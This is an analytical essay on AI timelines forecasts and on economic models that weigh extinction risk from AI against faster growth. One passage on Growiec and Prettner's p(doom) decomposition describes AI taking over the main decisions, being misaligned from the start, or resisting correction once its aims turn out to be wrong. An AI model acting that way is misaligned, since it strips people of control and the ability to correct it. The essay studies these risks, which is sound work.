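2. It extends the new trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the training requirement, which Davidson had taken from comparisons with the brain.
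3. It draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve passes through an estimate of today's share and reaches 100 percent at the requirement.
4. It runs forward from the present. Chips, staff, AI coders and research taste together improve the software, which raises effective compute until it meets the requirement.

Step 2 uses the horizon at an 80 percent success rate. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a median requirement of 125 years of human work, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave three years. An AI might need a very long horizon on METR's tasks to do much shorter pieces of real work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and often automatic tests, while work inside a company depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

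### When each doubling is easier than the last

The model has a growth factor, g, for the difficulty of successive doublings of the horizon. If g is 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. If g is 0.9, each doubling takes a 10 percent smaller increase than the one before, and the trend is superexponential, meaning it curves upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

When effective compute grows steadily, g applies to time as well. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

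D × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

or simply D × n when g is 1. Suppose that AI now has a horizon of one hour, that the next doubling takes five months and that a year of work is 2,000 hours. The table shows how many months AI would need to reach two possible requirements.

| Growth factor g | Months to a 1-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 71 | 140 |
| 1 | 55 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 43 | 60 |
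| 0.9 | 34 | 42 |

The growth factor, g, also determines how much the required horizon affects the date. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the date by almost three years when g is 1, but by only eight months when g is 0.9. When g is 0.9, even infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total, so the date can't be later than that, however long the required horizon is.

In the full model, changing this one input can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, but the effect depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's values, setting g to 1, which removes the upward curve, delayed the date by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon was doubling every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

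The main argument for a value below 1 rests on what a time horizon means. On a natural reading, an AI has a horizon of one month if people are the better choice for much longer coding tasks and the AI is the better choice for much shorter ones. An AI that outperformed people at every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. So if such an AI is coming, the horizon must eventually grow faster than steady doubling. The argument doesn't show when or how sharply growth would speed up, and Kokotajlo accepts that the change could be a sudden jump instead of a smooth curve.

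METR's data don't settle the matter either. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, which could be the start of the upward curve, but progress on other benchmarks sped up too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards the explanation that companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning rapidly, at a pace they could not keep up once it took most of their training compute. Other researchers have argued that a curve that levels off fits the data about as well as an exponential. Another group derived horizon growth from compute growth, in a model that rules out a software explosion. Under OpenAI's projected spending on compute, AI in that model reaches some milestones years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability.

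### What drives the date and what drives the takeoff

In the group's sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depends most on the growth factor, followed by the current doubling time and the horizon requirement. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The group defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

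Several other inputs can extend this second period beyond six and a half years. They include the research taste of the first Automated Coder, the loss from having a tenth of the compute for experiments, and how much further AI must improve after matching the best human researcher. In Lifland's median simulation, the period lasts five years. His own median estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Both were shorter than the simulation's partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

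The growth factor also affects this period, although the time horizon plays no direct part in it. In one set of runs, raising g from 0.9 to 1 lengthened the period from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the authors tested whether this happened only because the Automated Coder arrived later, when the supply of compute was growing more slowly. He set g to 0.99, which put the Automated Coder at the start of 2040, then got nearly the same date by lengthening the present doubling time instead. The period to superintelligence was four years and two months in both cases, so the growth factor seems to slow takeoff mainly by delaying its start.

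### The earlier dispute over the curve

The group had already argued publicly for an upward curve. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. A separate model supported the scenario's dates, using a superhuman coder as its milestone, which is somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. The forecasters gave about 40 percent weight each to steady doubling and to a curve on which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

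A computational physicist examined the code and objected that the 10 percent reduction in each successive doubling time was a single fixed value with no uncertainty range, although few inputs mattered more. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A reader of the scenario had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

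The physicist also found the arguments for the curve weak. The authors had suggested that progressing from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than progressing from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. The authors had also noted that companies were releasing AI systems sooner after training them. This counts against the curve, because if companies took longer to release early systems, release dates make progress look faster than it was.

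The authors withdrew that argument and paid the physicist $500 for finding errors, but they still thought an upward curve was plausible. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (titotal is the physicist's pen name) argues that without a model, forecasters have only intuition, and that intuition with a model is better. The authors had also considered it impractical to require a forecast to include everything that matters and have data for every part.

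The physicist was right that a range was missing. The December model's spread from 2028 to 2049 shows how much the fixed 10 percent had understated the uncertainty. But leaving out the curve would still have required a guess, because steady doubling is also an assumption about g.

The December model's later dates came mostly from other changes. With median inputs and an upward curve in both versions, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of improving software, and it contained a bug. Adding the compute needed for experiments accounted for another year, as did slower growth in chips and staff, and new values for other parameters accounted for the rest. At least half of the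 delay came from changes to the model's structure, which a ranking of the original parameters could not have revealed.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought that the AI Futures Model was too complex and far too sensitive to time horizon. In February 2026 he published a replacement that had taken him about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizon at all. Its two equations are

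growth rate of S = S^(−β) × (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly f rises with effective compute.

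Automating a share f of tasks multiplies effective human labour by 1/(1 − f), the smallest gain possible in Davidson's model. Kwa assumed AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of tasks in January 2026, which makes this factor between 1.33 and 2. He drew the inputs independently from ranges he calls educated guesses. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in late 2032 according to the note's summary, but in mid-2032 according to its later discussion. In most simulations, software also becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035.

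Kwa found that β and the speed of automation, v, are the two inputs that matter most. He gives 1/v a range of 1.5 to 4.2. The table shows what this range implies if AI automates 37.5 percent of tasks at the start and effective compute keeps growing at Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from chips).

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute, 50% to 73% of tasks | Growth in effective compute, 37.5% to 99% of tasks | Years for 37.5% to 99% |
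|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 2,100-fold | 3.0 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 2.1 million-fold | 5.7 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 2.1 billion-fold | 8.4 |

The years are only a guide, because automation speeds up software progress in the simulation while β and a slower supply of chips hold it back. Kwa reports that 99 percent automation arrives in 2034 even if β is 0.9. It arrives after 2036 only if both β and 1/v are high.

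Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ), hardly affects the date, although it might seem central to whether AI researchers can replace experiments. This is because labour and compute both grow quickly. With middle values for the other inputs, effective labour grows about 3.1-fold in the first year, while compute grows 2.6-fold. Staff doubles, and automation accounts for the remaining growth in effective labour. Raising labour's share from 12 to 35 percent, the whole of Kwa's range, therefore raises the growth in research output only from 2.4-fold to 2.5-fold.

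That result would not hold if the supply of new chips stopped. With compute fixed, the same change in labour's share would raise first-year growth in research output from 1.13-fold to 1.43-fold. Labour's share therefore matters for judging the effects of a limit on compute, though it is unimportant for a forecast in which the supply of chips continues.

Kwa made three assumptions that delay automation: capability never grows faster than its inputs allow, AI never does quite all of the research, and more work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. Kwa also assumed an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute, which makes automation earlier because it implies that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress.

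The model doesn't represent research taste separately or include feedback from the wider economy, so it can't forecast how AI would develop once AI outperforms human researchers. It is also hard to check against the past, since AI did little AI research before 2025.

One of the AI Futures Model's authors objected that the simulations gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the simulations implied. Removing 25 parameters makes a model easier to understand, but it also removes their uncertainty from the output, even if no one has learned more about them.

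### Coding uplift in place of time horizon

Kwa thought estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, could narrow the forecast more than time horizons had. Low uplift in 2025 followed by substantial uplift in 2026 would show that automation was rising steeply, which would make the latest dates in the forecast less likely. The AI Futures Model developer doubted that the evidence was good enough yet.

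Meanwhile, evidence was growing that an AI's time horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter than on METR's.

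In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight in its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder, and that people disagreed strongly about the upward curve. They kept time horizon as an "anchor" and added two more, coding uplift and revenue. Each anchor is a way to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

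For the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI could do all coding tasks. For the revenue anchor, the forecaster extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Lifland and colleagues also describe a version of the uplift method that needs only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the gain, uplift minus 1. If present uplift is u, the gain doubles every D months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of A, the time remaining is

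D × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings of 5 months each. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Threshold | Doubling time | Months to Automated Coder |
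|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 |

The result is linear in the doubling time, so a doubling time 30 percent shorter brings the date 30 percent closer. It is logarithmic in the other two inputs, so doubling the gain that an Automated Coder requires, or halving the current gain, adds only one doubling time.

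Even so, present uplift produces the widest swing in the table, because estimates of it differ so much. They range from 1.04 to 4, which means gains of 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold difference. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those results were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is an average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026.

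Epoch AI has tried to estimate uplift from a software repository's contribution history, but says the results are not causal evidence. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI, so the method uses language models to estimate this.

The short doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months after considering his colleagues' slower estimates.

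According to the AI Futures Project, the 1.25 in one survey was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 in the other was a geometric mean.

Kokotajlo reasoned that exaggeration by staff would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been increasing. That is true if staff overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by a fifth, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, and the doubling time falls from two months to 1.2. Steady exaggeration could hide even faster growth, though present uplift would also be lower than reported.

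The threshold is also a judgement. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that no speed-up of programmers shows that a company could do without people. If AI did 95 percent of coding instantly and people did the rest, uplift would be 20, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but a company that dismissed its engineers would never finish anything. One of the update's authors replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a valid sign of how close AI is to doing all of it.

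The new method makes the upward curve much less important. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 takes about four doublings, whereas going from a one-hour horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about eighteen. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the uplift forecast shortens from 21 months to 18, while the horizon forecast in the earlier table fell from 90 to 42. The new forecast depends less on an unknown future curve and more on a present-day value that is poorly measured, though better studies could improve the estimate.

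### Whether three agreeing anchors are independent

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so he was struck that the dates agreed "independently", and he became slightly more confident.

Agreement between estimates is most informative when their methods could have gone wrong independently. If three estimates each have a typical error of 24 months, their average has a typical error of 14 months when the errors are independent, but 22 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, the extra estimates improve accuracy very little.

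The correlation is probably high, because the same person chose the inputs for all three anchors and the anchors share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of chips and staff and its account of how research improves software. An error in any of these shared parts would move all three dates together. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

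The revenue anchor left a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and used median rates of five- to sevenfold. At tenfold growth, revenue would reach any given threshold in 78 percent of the time it would take at sixfold growth. Readers also pointed out that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its own programmers.

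If the anchors alone determined the date, forecasters using the same anchors should agree. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These medians reflect personal adjustments for factors outside the model as well as different inputs, so comparing them is only a rough test. Still, the results varied more between forecasters than Kokotajlo's varied between methods, which suggests that his general view of AI progress contributed a good deal to the agreement between his methods.

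Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method as agreeing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the same group wrote the scenario, and the score depends on the averaging method. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Coding uplift, the measure most relevant to the forecast, was much further behind the scenario than the overall score implied.

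### How the forecasts moved

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, after they adjusted for factors outside their models.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
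| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 the dates moved later, mainly because the group changed the model, but in April 2026 they moved earlier because of new data and new judgements about that data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

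The August forecasts were conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group had not applied consistently before. They also remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

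All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI for which a company would sooner lose its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given an even chance of this by the end of 2028. The update combines several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
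|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulation that doesn't show the estimated acceleration. This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model has the right structure and only its inputs were uncertain. But the remaining simulations use combinations of inputs that the group had thought very unlikely, and filtering would not remove a structural error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a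 speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

The forecast is also sensitive to the range around METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI would be multiplying the rate of progress by 1.24. If progress were three times the historical rate, with the same share due to AI, the multiplier would be 2.6. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others also changed their forecast dates after METR's estimate, but that many remained sceptical.

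A speed-up of 1.7 would also be hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In his equations, AI multiplies human labour, and this multiple (the labour uplift) raised to the power α gives the speed-up in software progress. With the middle values of his ranges, α is about 0.21, so a speed-up of 1.7 would require a labour uplift of about 12. At the top of his range, where α is 0.35, it would still require an uplift of 4.6. He assumed an uplift of between 1.33 and 2 for January. Either uplift had risen very quickly by November, AI was helping in ways that his equations omit, or METR's estimate was too high.

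## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

A forecast of when AI will take over research doesn't help decide whether to welcome it. Economists have tried to calculate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster growth. Charles Jones, whose growth law researchers apply to AI progress, found in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the answer depends heavily on one parameter, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

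He imagines a planner who decides, on everyone's behalf, to run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a constant yearly hazard δ that humanity dies out. The planner then switches the AI off, and the survivors keep the consumption they have reached for ever. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner chooses T to maximise

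e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from the new level of consumption, where c₀ is consumption today. Extinction counts as zero utility.

### Why curvature matters so much

Jones uses a standard formula for utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or ū + log c when η is 1

Here, as in GATE, η is the curvature of utility, also called relative risk aversion. If consumption rises by one percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η percent. Doubling consumption therefore cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half when η is 1 and to a quarter when η is 2. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death.

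When η is above 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This figure comes from American policymakers valuing a life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, against average consumption of about $40,000. If consumption today is set to 1, utility today is 6 at every curvature. At a curvature of 2, utility can't exceed 7, so the average American already has 86 percent of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could bring.

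The planner should keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With growth of 10 percent a year, the rule gives these running times and total risks of extinction (the column for a 0.5 percent hazard is an added calculation):

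| Curvature | Hazard 0.5% a year | Hazard 1% a year | Hazard 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 years, 50% risk | 40 years, 33% risk | Never run it |
| 2 | 11 years, 5% risk | 4.5 years, 4% risk | Never run it |
| 3 | 5.7 years, 3% risk | 2.4 years, 2% risk | Never run it |

At a curvature of 1 and a hazard of 1 percent, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. At a curvature of 2 and the same hazard, the planner stops once people are 57 percent richer. Jones says his hazards are "completely made up".

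Curvature determines how long the planner runs the AI but not whether to start. With a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption, so the planner refuses at any curvature. If a year of life were worth less than 5 times consumption, the planner would run the AI. In a later paper, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. At that value, a planner with a curvature of 1 would run the AI for about five years.

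Assuming that growth stops when the AI is turned off also makes running it look better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With a curvature just above 1, these changes cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

### When AI also makes people live longer

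In a second model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
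|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a higher curvature. At 2, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth, because both bring people close to the same ceiling on utility, and ordinary growth would get them there eventually.

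The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer lives. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both affect how much life there will be. In his model, the planner discounts the future at a rate that includes the death rate, so halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything. Once curvature is 2 or more, whether AI would cut mortality therefore matters far more than how fast it would make the economy grow.

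### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones's risk arises only when people use the AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, allow for disasters that come later. They divide the probability of doom into two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, and p₃ that it is misaligned from the start. p₄ is the probability that an AI that starts with good aims can't be corrected when those aims turn out to be wrong. Such an AI might pursue an objective that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or ignore dangerous side effects of growth. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent.

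Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. So the planner in their model compares growth of 1.75 percent a year and no risk from AI with much faster growth and some risk. A reader who thinks people could have most of the faster growth while staying in charge would reject this assumption, and the comparison that depends on it.

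The next table uses the paper's central discount rate of 3 percent. It shows the largest immediate extinction risk the planner would accept and, in a separate scenario where extinction is certain, how late extinction would have to come for the AI to be worth having.

| Curvature | Risk accepted, 10% growth | Risk accepted, 40% growth | Wait for certain extinction, 10% growth | Wait for certain extinction, 40% growth |
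|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any short of 100% | Any short of 100% | 40 years | 17 years |
| 1 | 20% | 53% | 68 years | 37 years |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.30% | 210 years | 194 years |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 389 years | 378 years |

Above a curvature of 1, the speed of growth barely affects the decision. Quadrupling the growth rate raises the accepted risk by 33 percentage points at a curvature of 1, but by only about a tenth of a point at 1.5. In the paper's preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5 and 30 percent growth, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

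A more patient planner accepts more risk on one side of this divide and less on the other. With 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the immediate extinction risk the planner accepts from 34 to 88 percent at a curvature of 1, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent at a curvature of 1.5. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless describe patience as making the planner bolder.

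The risks in the lower rows are tiny mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life, not just because of curvature. At a curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk for 10 percent growth, thousands of times the risk theirs accepts. Jones adjusts the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six times consumption, whatever the curvature. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so the value of a year of life rises steeply with curvature. The last column below repeats their calculation for 30 percent growth with Jones's value of life.

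| Curvature | Risk they find acceptable | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the bottom row implies that a year of life is worth almost $1.9 billion, and nobody behaves as if that were true. The claim that a planner would accept almost no risk therefore depends on an implausible value of life. When the value of life is held fixed, changing the curvature still reduces the acceptable risk from 59 to 8 percent.

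### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build the AI and asks what share of income people should spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

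In the model, some of the risk cannot be removed, and each extra dollar spent on the rest reduces it by less than the one before. With the central values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year until the danger has passed. The table shows the results of changing one of Jones's inputs at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range in the simulation | Best share of GDP at a lower and a higher value |
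|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% (at 0.5%), 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% (at 20%), 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% (at 20%), 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million), 20.2% (at $15 million) |
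| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% (at 5), 10.2% (at 20) |

The value of a life is based on evidence about what people will pay for safety, but the other inputs are assumptions. The third row also shows a weakness of testing one input at a time. Spending is lower at both 20 and 80 percent than at 50, because weak measures aren't worth much money and strong ones don't need much. Comparing only the two ends therefore understates how much this input matters.

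Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn independently from their ranges. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly runs in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Raising the top of the range for extinction risk from 2 to 10 percent lifted the average to 20.7 percent of GDP and cut the share of runs with no spending to 13 percent.

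Jones kept curvature at 2 throughout, but it hardly affects how much to spend on safety. Solving his equation with the central inputs gives safety spending of 18 percent of GDP at a curvature of 1 and 14 percent at 3. Because he fixes the value of a life separately, curvature affects only how much it hurts to give up part of today's income. Curvature dominates the decision to run the AI, but the size of the risk and the effect of the money matter most in the decision about safety spending.

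Growiec and Prettner get much larger figures. Even at a curvature of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice looks bearable in their model because income grows by 30 percent a year.

### Whether anyone can measure curvature

Economists estimate curvature from how people save, buy insurance, respond to prices and rate their own happiness. In one analysis, the pooled average of 1,711 estimates for the United States and Britain was 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. If that is right, utility has a ceiling. But in Jones's second model, with 10 percent growth and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk is still 21 percent at the bottom of that interval, 8.5 percent at the average and 4.6 percent at the top.

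Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that behaviour cannot reveal how fast the value of money declines as income rises without strong assumptions. Choices show which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Someone might choose between gambles as if maximising the average logarithm of her income, while her wellbeing rises in direct proportion to the sure income she would accept in place of each gamble. Her choices would be the same if her wellbeing rose with the square root of that sure income. The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid this problem by assuming that people faced with risk maximise their expected wellbeing. Hammitt argues that no data could confirm this assumption, so analysts have to choose how to weight income by judgement.

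How far this objection damages Jones's model depends on what question the planner is meant to answer. If the planner only works out which gambles a typical person would take with her own life, the relevant evidence is her attitude to risk, which researchers can measure. If the planner weighs one person's gain against another person's death, the model needs a way to compare gains and losses between people, and choosing one is a moral decision. The models use the same number for attitude to risk, for this moral comparison, and for the wish to spread consumption evenly over time, even though people seem to dislike risk more than uneven consumption. Growiec and Prettner accept that nobody knows how any of these attitudes relates to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

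### Incomes far beyond anything measured

According to Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), economists know little about the value of extra money to people whose after-tax income, adjusted for household size, is below about $14,000 or above about $140,000. Growth of 10 percent a year would raise an income of $40,000 to $140,000 in under 13 years, and growth of 30 percent would do so in about four.

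Extrapolation is a bigger problem for the answers that accept more risk than for the cautious ones. At a curvature of 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, Jones's planner stops when average consumption reaches about $63,000, well within the range economists have studied. At a curvature of 1, the planner continues to $2.2 million. The results for infinite consumption depend entirely on extrapolation.

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling on wellbeing is fixed. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that extra horses soon add very little, and would conclude that wellbeing has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person today is probably better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. In his model, new kinds of goods raise the ceiling in proportion to their number, so wellbeing can grow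 without limit even though curvature is above 1 at any given time.

New products could change Jones's result substantially. At a curvature of 2, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so if the alternative were staying at today's consumption forever, infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 14 percent. If new products doubled the ceiling to 14, that maximum would rise to 57 percent. This comparison is too favorable to AI, because ordinary growth would also bring new products, only more slowly. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell suggests inferring it from the gap between people's attitudes to risk and to saving.

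### Objections to the planner

Some economists reject maximising altogether. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that building advanced AI within an economy devoted to growth is a source of risk. They would replace optimisation with "satisficing", or aiming for enough instead of as much as possible, within social and environmental limits. On this view, no amount of extra growth could justify risking extinction once people have enough. Somebody would still have to decide how much is enough, and what risks are acceptable on behalf of people who have less than that.

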